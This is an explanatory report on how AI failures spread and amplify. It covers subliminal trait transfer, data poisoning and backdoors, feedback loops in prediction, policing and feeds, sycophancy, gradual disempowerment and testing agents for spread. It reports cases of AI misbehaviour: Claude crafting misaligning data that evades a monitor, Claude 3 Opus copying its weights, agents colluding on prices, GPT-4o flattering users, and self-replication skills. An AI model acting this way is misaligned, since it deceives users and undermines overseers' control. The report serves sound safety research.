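A teacher model can also pass a specific trait to a student model through training text that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. In one version, researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains words. A student trained on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example answer.

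As part of the explanation, Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any text cannot move the student away from the teacher. Most of their attempts to pass traits between different models failed, and they concluded that the two models need a shared base, or at least closely matched behaviour.

That would make changing the base model a strong safeguard, but newer results weaken the case. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that, in models that had not yet had chat training, transfer does not require the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Other researchers have suggested that Cloud and colleagues' attempts failed because different models represent numbers differently, and that ordinary language transfers traits between models more easily. Changing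 the base model probably makes transfer less likely, but it does not guarantee protection.

A second dispute concerns whether the effect matters outside small experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the main weights. In that study, the effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not require low-rank training. The two studies used different setups, and no experiment has yet settled which is closer to what large developers do.

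A teacher model can pass a trait to a student that never reads the teacher's text. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students wrote their own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. The students acquired the trait from the scores alone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports the same for misalignment, meaning harmful aims or conduct that the developer did not intend, when a teacher only scored words that the student had chosen. Developers often use one model to grade another, and a filter that inspects the text will find nothing wrong. Both studies stop after one transfer from teacher to student, so neither tests whether the student would make an equally biased judge.

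### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a subliminal trait for longer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those lists, then wrote lists for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. They ran three of these chains.

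When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first generation of models mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 56% in the next generation and 21% in the tenth. After the first drop, each generation's rate was on average about 90% of the previous one's. The loop gain was below 1, so this failure was self-limiting.

The trait was fading slowly, though, by an average of about 7% per generation between the fifth and tenth generations. At that pace, its rate takes nearly ten generations to halve, or about five years if a new generation appears every six months. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

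A tester who read only the models' answers could also have missed the trait. When the researchers removed the default instructions that had accompanied every training example, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the first models' on every question. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activity, again without the default instructions, the original model mentioned owls in about 19% of answers. No one has tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on.

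These chains probably overstate how well such traits survive, because two of the three began with teachers chosen for having a high share of answers that passed the numbers-only filter. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a further chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few examples passed the filter and the trait died out.

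Each model in a chain also has only one student. If every affected model had three, there would be 243 models in the fifth generation, each mentioning owls in roughly 30% of answers. The number of affected models would grow while the trait weakened in each. A loop gain below 1 therefore does not rule out an R above 1, and a thousand slightly biased models may do more harm than one strongly biased one. Real students learn from many sources, most of which lack the trait, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether this mixing would dilute or reinforce the trait.

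### When a trait gets stronger

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested directly whether traits grow stronger over generations of models. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and trained each generation on the output of the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth generation or later.

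When each generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, traits mostly faded or held steady. One lasted for 20 generations without growing. A trait grew in 12 of the 270 runs in which models wrote free-form documents. In the chat experiments, growth depended on small details. The belief in luck grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but faded almost to zero when it trained on 26. In ten repeats of the 24-example run, with the same first model but new random numbers, the belief never grew. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats of another run.

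Growth also tended to ruin the models. The one with the strongest belief in luck ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis. People would soon stop using such a model, and a simple filter could remove its text.

Preference training, in which the developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one and avoid the other, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, and they trained each new generation from the latest weights. Traits then grew in many settings, in some runs to the maximum. The answers mostly remained coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each generation started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one setup where traits still grew, the scores stopped rising after the second generation.

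Imitation weakens a trait a little each round, because the student copies its teacher imperfectly. Preference training pushes the model further from its starting point, and the pushes add up if each round begins where the last one ended. So the loop closes here, with a gain above 1. But the researchers created the push by always marking the newest model's answer as the preferred one. This doesn't show whether real users reward a trait such as flattery consistently enough to have the same effect.

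These experiments were small, with only 12 test questions for each trait. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own articles. A trait can therefore grow through imitation, though this was rare in the larger set of tests.

### Poisoned documents

Someone can also plant a fault in training data on purpose, which researchers call *data poisoning*. A common aim is to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents affected models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the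 smallest.

If the number of poisoned documents matters but their share of the training data does not, adding clean text offers no protection. The share may matter for some kinds of poison, however. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that depended on the share. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, both 40%.

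Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even make the failure worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that had no visible effect when a model trained on them alone. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the model acquired a backdoor, probably because the contrast let it learn when the behaviour applied. Old human data limit model collapse, but they may not limit poisoning.

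None of these studies tested whether a model with a backdoor passes it on to its successors. In most cases it probably would not, because the model produces ordinary text until someone supplies the trigger. Suppose 100,000 of the model's pages enter the next training set. If one in 1,000 shows the fault, the next model trains on 100 faulty pages, and nobody knows whether that is enough to pass the fault on. If one in 400 shows it, the next model trains on 250. A fault that appears in everyday output is therefore much more likely to be inherited than one that appears only after a rare trigger.

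The same backdoor can still appear in one model after another without any model passing it to the next. If the 250 documents stay online, every developer that collects them may train the backdoor into its next model. This would be a common-cause failure spread over several years. Removing the documents would protect future models, but removing an affected model's output would not.

### Harmless-looking data and stories about AI

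Some training data mislead a model without looking dangerous. Earlier research found that narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether a screening program would catch such data. They told Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, and let it practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

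The test was deliberately one-sided. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the misaligned models. Claude was also told to get past the monitor and could see when it had failed. A faulty model doing its ordinary work has no such instructions or feedback, so its output would slip through less often than these results might suggest. The experiment did not test what another model would learn from the misaligned model's writing. The closest evidence is from Roe and colleagues, who included misalignment among the traits they passed through documents. The misalignment grew in some runs with very little data, but held steady or faded when they used more.

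Texts about misbehaving AI are also a concern, because a model may learn from them how AI systems are expected to act. In the experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus became far more likely to copy out its own weights after training on documents about plans to retrain it. One round of training on documents about a model's situation can change its behaviour a great deal.

For the failure to amplify itself, the resulting misbehaviour would have to lead to more text of the same kind, with at least as strong an effect on the next model. The number of texts could easily grow, since one serious incident can lead to thousands of news articles. But people write those articles and mostly condemn what the AI did, so training on them might discourage the misbehaviour instead. No experiment described here has measured how the text that follows misbehaviour affects the next model. Until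 one does, it is better to treat such texts as a possible starting point for a failure than as evidence that the failure amplifies itself.

### How well the brakes work

Adding new human data is the best-understood way to limit model collapse. In the regression example, if a tenth of each generation's data is new and real, the rest comes from the previous model, and the developer keeps no older data, each estimate moves a tenth of the way back towards the truth. The loop gain falls from 1 to 0.9, and the average squared error levels off at about 5.3 times V instead of rising indefinitely. If half of the data is real, the error levels off at 1.3 times V. An archive of web text from before 2022 is nearly free of AI writing, but it contains nothing about later events, so developers also need a continuing supply of new human data.

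Filtering works best on faults that are visible in the text, but the owl preference passed through a filter that allowed only digits and punctuation. A developer can instead estimate how much each training example contributes to the unwanted behaviour and remove those that contribute most. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) did this with examples of bad advice. In models from several families, removing the most influential 20% of examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. Estimates made with one model were mostly less useful for others, so a developer may need to repeat the work for each new model. The method also requires a test that reveals the fault, and a test could miss a fault that appears only under particular instructions.

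Provenance records show where each piece of training text came from. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by provenance among the proposed remedies for collapse, though accumulation can prevent collapse without it. Records may be more useful for inherited faults, because a developer that discovers a fault in one model could look up which later models trained on its text and check those first. Web pages rarely carry such records, and someone who plants poisoned text has no reason to label it. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's output, could fill some of the gaps. Vo and colleagues describe earlier work in which a specially designed test could detect a watermark in a student model that had trained on the marked text.

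Changing the base model, or mixing teachers with different bases, interferes with the hidden signals behind subliminal learning. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tested mixing on a small digit-recognition task in which a student learned digits from a teacher's indirect signals. The student reached 64.3% accuracy with one teacher, 34.8% with two teachers that had different starting weights, and 19.8% with five. The interference may be weaker in language models, since there is evidence that traits can pass between models with different bases.

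Training each generation from a clean base model is the best-supported way to keep a fault from growing, because it stopped almost all of the amplification in the preference experiments. But it removes only what is stored in the weights, so the fault can still reach the new model if the developer keeps the old model's answers in the training set or keeps using the old model as a judge.

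## Judging failures that feed back through people and institutions

A model can change its own future training data without writing any of it. For example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each clip, features the clips it expects them to watch longest, and trains its next model on what people then watched. This loop has a gain, like the market loops and the retraining on AI text described earlier, but here the gain depends on how strongly people and institutions react to the system, and developers rarely know how strong that reaction is.

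### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The lender whose high interest rates cause defaults makes predictions of this kind. Developers usually cope with shifting data by retraining: they deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a stable model if

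ε < γ/β

Here ε is the world's *sensitivity*, a limit on how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. A larger γ means the error measure that training minimises has a more sharply defined minimum, and β limits how quickly that measure's slope changes as the model or the data change. The loop gain is at most εβ/γ, so the condition keeps it below 1. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to settle.

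Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time as an example with a single number to predict. Suppose people would watch a certain video for 2 minutes if the prediction had no influence. Each predicted minute earns the video more promotion, which adds ε minutes to the time people really watch. Each new model predicts what the last one brought about:

next prediction = 2 + ε × current prediction

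With squared error as the measure, γ equals β, so the threshold is ε = 1. Both cases in the table start from a prediction of 6 minutes.

| Times retrained | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 89 |

When ε is 0.5, the first model's error fades and the prediction settles at 4 minutes, twice what people would have watched without the loop. A self-limiting loop can therefore still cause a lasting change. When ε is 1.2, the prediction grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as the length of the video.

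Strong reactions can also make predictions swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With repeated retraining, the predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers cause a similar swing when they all take the road an app recommended as clear.

Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions can limit the feedback. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 1.5, the gain in the second case falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the prediction settles at about 6.7 minutes. People then watch for 10 minutes, so the prediction stays a third too low. But if every video has the same ε, the predictions still rank the videos by underlying appeal, which may be all the platform needs.

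A developer can also estimate the gain from three successive models by dividing the second change in their predictions by the first. In the second case, the predictions go from 6 to 9.2 to 13.04, so the changes are 3.2 and 3.84, and the gain is 1.2. If viewers' tastes and reactions stayed the same between models, the developer can detect the growth this way long before the predictions become absurd.

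### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police patrols find crime only where they go. If a city decides where to send patrols next based on the crimes they find, a neighbourhood can keep its extra patrols simply because it had them before. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood and each ball for a recorded crime. Every day one officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

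Even if crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the split of patrols settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one neighbourhood ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol the red neighbourhood more, that neighbourhood's final share is 60% on average. The extra patrols there find just enough extra crime to maintain the imbalance on average. The loop gain is therefore 1 on average, and an initial imbalance tends neither to grow nor to fade.

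When the crime rates differ, the imbalance grows. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. This can take a very long time. If each neighbourhood starts with ten records and we ignore chance, the second neighbourhood's share reaches 60% after about 1,400 records but 90% only after hundreds of billions.

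Real systems can reach that point much sooner because they give more weight to recent records, which reflect recent patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of being removed each day. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but the model ended up sending practically all of them there.

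Crimes that residents report partly limit the feedback, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime equally often, but there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area.

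Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger share where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood and 10% to another, the system keeps each crime found in the first with a 10% probability and each crime found in the second with a 90% probability. If the two have equal crime rates, they then add records at the same pace (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). A police department could filter its data this way without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, the filtered forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

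The filter removes only the distortion caused by where patrols go. It may not help if officers record minor offences in one neighbourhood and overlook them in another. The simulations also can't show how strong the loop is in a real police department, where commanders use other information too.

### Recommendation feeds

Social media feeds seem able to create a runaway loop. People click, the ranking program learns from the clicks, and the new ranking influences what they click on next. Many observers fear that this drives users towards political extremes. Experiments have mostly tested one link in the loop, how a feed affects its reader's views, and most have found a weak effect.

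In a large study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also reports little effect from slanted recommendations among nearly 9,000 people who used an imitation of YouTube. But according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, those participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which is little time for a feedback loop to operate.

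*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap between people's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. This is a small change, but in recent decades the gap has taken about two and a half years, on average, to grow by that much.

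Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected polarisation. A likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The Meta study only switched algorithms off, so it could have missed such an effect.

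These results suggest that the loop between one user and one feed is self-limiting, at least over a few weeks. Its gain would exceed 1 only if a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in someone's opinions changed their feed by more than the original switch did, which seems unlikely.

If angry posts get the most attention, people may write more of them, and everyone's feed gets angrier. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds hardly alters the attention writers get for angry posts, so it leaves out this feedback loop through writers. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised. Nobody has measured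 the gain of the whole loop on a real platform.

### Chats that reinforce themselves

A conversation with a chatbot is a much shorter loop. The user's message shapes the reply, the reply shapes the next message, and both stay in the context. A model can also run a loop like this without a person. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues had language models repeatedly revise social media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The models' weights never changed, so the increase in toxicity came entirely from revising against feedback.

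Feedback can also change a model's weights. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that one cause was giving too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Users approved of agreeable answers, and training on that approval made the model more agreeable.

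OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, after widespread complaints. One company's change to one model had brought the flattery to a service with 500 million weekly users, so for those users it was a common-cause failure. It might have become self-amplifying if OpenAI had kept training each new version on ratings of the previous one. The company stopped after one version, so the episode shows that ratings can feed back into a model's behavior, but not whether the loop's gain exceeded 1.

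The most serious reports concern *delusional spirals*, in which a chatbot encourages a user's false beliefs over a long exchange. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every user's conversations, the chatbot professed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The study included only people who reported harm, so it can't show how common such spirals are.

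*DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals. It tested how they replied to 677 conversation histories, taken from the transcripts of 18 people who had been through such spirals. Because the transcripts are fixed, the person cannot react to the new reply. The test therefore measures the chatbot's side of the feedback loop, but not whether the user's belief would have grown or faded.

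*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of frequency. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though a rate of one in a thousand would still mean a thousand cases per million conversations. Rates were higher on subjects such as relationships. The share of conversations that showed potential for distortion also rose over time, which could reflect changes in the models, in the users or in what people ask about.

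Most of this harm probably stays with the person chatting. A delusion can deepen with every message (a loop gain above 1) and still have an R of zero because nobody else adopts it. But sometimes the harm reaches other people. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes wrote entire personal messages on sensitive matters, which users appeared to send word for word. A one-sided account of a quarrel can reach the other party this way, though a hurtful message counts as a further case only if the recipient comes to share the false belief.

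Ratings can spread a failure to far more people. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. If a developer trains on such ratings without correcting for this, one user's satisfaction with a harmful answer makes similar answers more likely for everyone. A developer can prevent this by giving less weight to immediate approval, but that won't stop a failure that is already escalating in someone's chat.

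### Does reliance weaken correction?

After people complained about an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI withdrew it within days. The biggest disagreement about these feedback loops is whether such corrections will keep working as society hands more work and decisions to AI.

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that people may not keep correcting AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. AI makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as less crime. A police force could reduce reports by discouraging victims from coming forward. At first people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems grow more complicated, supervising them becomes too hard for people, so they hand supervision over to AI as well. The supervising AI then pursues measurable goals of its own.

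Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, those people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them.

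In both arguments, the failure raises the loop gain by weakening the correction that would limit it. Suppose growing reliance on AI would increase some harm by 20% a year, and regulators and courts remove 30% of it each year. The yearly factor is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the harm shrinks. If reliance leaves regulators and courts able to remove only 10%, the factor becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the harm grows even though reliance still adds the same 20% a year.

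Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that disempowerment scenarios include the feedback that worsens the problem but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or autonomy organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 for rules on AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to resist than earlier workers were. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI in different ways, which makes a uniform slide towards disempowerment less likely.

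The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, protests and regulation, but argue that each becomes less effective once employers and governments can do without people, and that countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. The historical cases don't settle this, because employers in 1811 still needed workers, and the direct effects of the machine-breaking were mostly short-lived. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, since it could include major social conflict.

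Other critics point to aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where institutions learned to manage serious hazards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a serious objection but notes that past success shows only that improvement is possible. Institutions can improve every year and still fall further behind the hazards they are trying to manage. *DelusionEval* mentions one current response, in which states are demanding that AI companies guard against "delusional outputs".

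*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models what happens when institutions lose the skills they need to challenge AI decisions. In the model, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These timelines follow from assumptions about how fast skills decay, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

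The evidence on chatbots suggests that whether a failure limits itself depends largely on whether people dislike it. OpenAI quickly repaired the flattery in GPT-4o because users found it obvious and irritating. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those with more potential for harm got better ratings and became more common over time. Complaints and competition between companies do little to limit a failure that customers enjoy.

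Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how far democratic processes still influence outcomes. The first two measure reliance on AI, which both sides expect to grow, so evidence about how well harms are corrected would be more decisive. Slower repair of known harms in the industries and countries that rely most on AI would support the views of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues, as would governments repeatedly abandoning restrictions on AI under competitive pressure. The critics' view would gain support if repairs stayed as fast and lasting in those industries and countries as elsewhere, and if organisations that regretted handing work to AI could take it back at a bearable cost.

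A long period without serious failures would be weak evidence that institutions are adapting well. The critics would expect such a period if they were, but Christiano expects one too, because people who are good at fixing small failures "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all" before a failure too large to reverse.

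## Testing for amplification before deployment

A test that finds no failures can be as uninformative as a long period without them. Suppose testers run an AI agent 3,000 times and see no failures. If one run in 1,000 failed on average, they would still have a 5% chance of getting this result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A million runs after release could still contain 1,000 seed failures.

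After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The runs also have to differ. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each without a failure, up to about a tenth of the situations the agent will meet could still cause one.

Testers can plant a seed and count the cases that follow instead of waiting for a rare seed to appear. They can use the count to estimate R and predict how far the seeds that testing missed will spread. If R is 0.8, 1,000 seeds lead to about 5,000 cases, while if R is 1.6, three seeds have a 95% chance of causing an outbreak.

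### Mapping the routes

Suppose a company plans to sell an office agent that answers email, edits shared documents and keeps notes for its next session. In a pilot at a firm with 1,000 staff, 15% of the staff have an agent, and the company expects this to reach 40%. The testers need a *tracer*, something harmless that they can follow from agent to agent. They choose a made-up statement that the fourth-floor printer is called Marigold, along with a request to mention it to colleagues.

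Testers begin by listing every place where the agent can write and every place where any agent can read. Any place on both lists is a route by which a failure could spread. To check the lists, the testers have one agent write a different string in each place, then they search the other agents' contexts for those strings. For each route, they record whether the agent can use it without a person's approval and whether text left there survives a restart. This might take two engineers a week.

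Mapping the routes between agents comes first because missing one makes the later estimates too low. Some routes were built for another purpose, like the package store that OpenAI's agents used for messages in July 2026. In another example, from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight Claude agents played rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

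### Measuring adoption and fidelity

Next, the testers put the tracer in an email that each of 400 agents reads during ordinary work, and 88 of them (22%) adopt it. This rate measures how agents respond to the testers' wording, but in an outbreak almost every agent would read a version written by another agent.

The testers therefore let affected agents keep working, give their output to fresh agents, and repeat this for five hops. Of 150 messages and documents that affected agents write, 60 still contain the tracer, a fidelity of 40%. Of 400 agents that read another agent's version, 60 (15%) adopt it. These are the figures to use for R. Testing a single hop would not be enough, because success rates fell over successive rounds in Palisade's replication tests and rose in Anthropic's.

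If each simulated session costs $1, these tests cost about $950. The testers should report adoption separately for each model version and set of instructions, because an average of 15% could hide one configuration in which nearly every agent adopts the tracer. They should also count how many of the agents within reach run the same model.

### Estimating fan-out and time to correction

The pilot has too few agents to show the fan-out at full scale, but an analyst can estimate it from the firm's records. Suppose each employee's messages and documents reach 20 colleagues a day, counting each colleague once. An affected agent would then reach three other agents a day if 15% of staff have agents, and eight if 40% do. The estimate takes a few days and requires the firm's agreement. The analyst should also look for hubs, such as a template that every agent opens, because an average can hide them.

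To estimate the time to correction, the testers plant the tracer in 30 pilot agents and wait until each agent drops it or someone removes it. The average is two days. The test needs little computing but takes several weeks. The testers should restart the agents during the test, because saved notes can bring the tracer back. If the agents kept no notes, the tracer would disappear when the session ended, after half a day on average, and R would be a quarter as large.

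Human approval can also slow the spread. In this product, a person approves email to outsiders, but the agent sends internal messages and edits documents without approval. Someone who approves 200 messages a day may read few of them closely, so the testers can measure how well approval works by putting messages containing the tracer into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

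### Calculating R and its range

| Quantity | Estimate | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached per day | 8 | 6 to 10 | Firm's records, scaled to the planned size |
| Days affected | 2 | 1.4 to 3 | 30 planted cases |
| Output that still contains the tracer | 40% | 32% to 48% | 60 of 150 items |
| Adoption after reading it | 15% | 12% to 19% | 60 of 400 agents |

The best estimate is R = 8 × 2 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.36 at the pilot's size, so a tracer that soon died out in the pilot would provide little evidence about the full product.

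Multiplying all the low figures gives an R of 0.3, and multiplying all the high ones gives 2.7. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the testers can combine them on a logarithmic scale by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.6. This range accounts for errors in the four measurements but not for a route missing from the map.

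The testers then use the high end of the range to compare how fast the failure would spread with how fast the company could stop it. If R is 1.6 and each agent stays affected for two days, each case causes 0.8 new cases a day, while affected agents recover at a rate of 0.5 a day. The number of affected agents therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 a day and doubles about every 2.3 days. If the company needs a week to notice the problem and three days to install a filter, one case will have grown to about 20 by then. If the company reviews its records only once a month, the failure could spread to most of its 400 agents before the next review.

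### What to do when the range includes 1

A range of 0.5 to 1.6 is not a pass. A seed leads to two cases on average at the low end, but at the high end an outbreak could reach about 256 of the 400 agents, even if no agent adopts the tracer twice.

More measurement would help if the best estimate were far from 1. Here the time to correction causes nearly half of the uncertainty, so it is the first thing to measure again. But even 120 planted cases instead of 30 would narrow the range only to about 0.6 to 1.4, so after more weeks of waiting the company still would not know whether the failure grows.

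Lowering R is better. A cut of about 40% would bring the high end of its range below 1. Each night, the company could delete notes based on other agents' text. If this shortened the time an agent stays affected from two days to one, the range would fall to about 0.3 to 0.8. Limiting the product to 20% of staff would have the same effect, provided the agents were spread across the firm. If they all went to one department, each could reach nearly as many other agents as it would if everyone in the firm had one.

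The testers should then repeat the measurements, because an agent that loses its notes may start saving text in a shared document. If the new range for R stays below 1, the company can release the product in stages. The Gradient Institute, which studies risks from groups of agents, recommends testing that gradually increases the exposure to possible harm. A few cases per seed would be acceptable for a wrong printer name but too many for an unauthorised payment, so a person would need to approve payments whatever the value of R.

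### Ranking the indicators

The indicators below run from the strongest evidence of a link to real spread to the weakest. The costs are for the office agent.

| Indicator | Cost | Best evidence of a link to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out at planned scale | A few days of analysis | Two versions of Code Red that differed mainly in how many new targets they reached |
| Time to correction, including memory that survives a restart | Several weeks of waiting | Slower spread of Code Red after patching; agents that reloaded a harmful message after every restart |
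| Routes out of the system | Two engineers for a week | OpenAI's package store in July 2026 |
| Adoption after exposure | $800 | Laboratory tests; over 90% of active board users joined the July attack |
| Fidelity over several hops | $150 | Laboratory tests |
| Share of agents on one model | A simple count | Many cases of identical errors, but little evidence about spread |
| Actions without human approval | A few hours of reviewers' time | No direct comparison of spread with and without approval |

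Fan-out ranks first because Code Red was close to a controlled experiment on a real network. Adoption ranks lower because the July figure comes from agents that were already cooperating, and the laboratory tests rarely checked whether an agent that adopted a failure passed it on.

A low place in the table means the evidence is weak, but the effect could still be large. If reviewers stopped half of the messages containing the tracer, R would fall by half. Nobody has measured this in a real outbreak, so the company should rely on its own reviewers' results instead of assuming that approval works.

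### Testing skills and whole chains

A developer can also test whether a model has the skills it would need to spread. Black and colleagues designed RepliBench to test self-replication skills in four areas: obtaining model weights, installing copies on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 results, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in nine groups. If tries are independent, a 50% chance over ten tries is only about 7% per try, so a copy with one try would usually fail.

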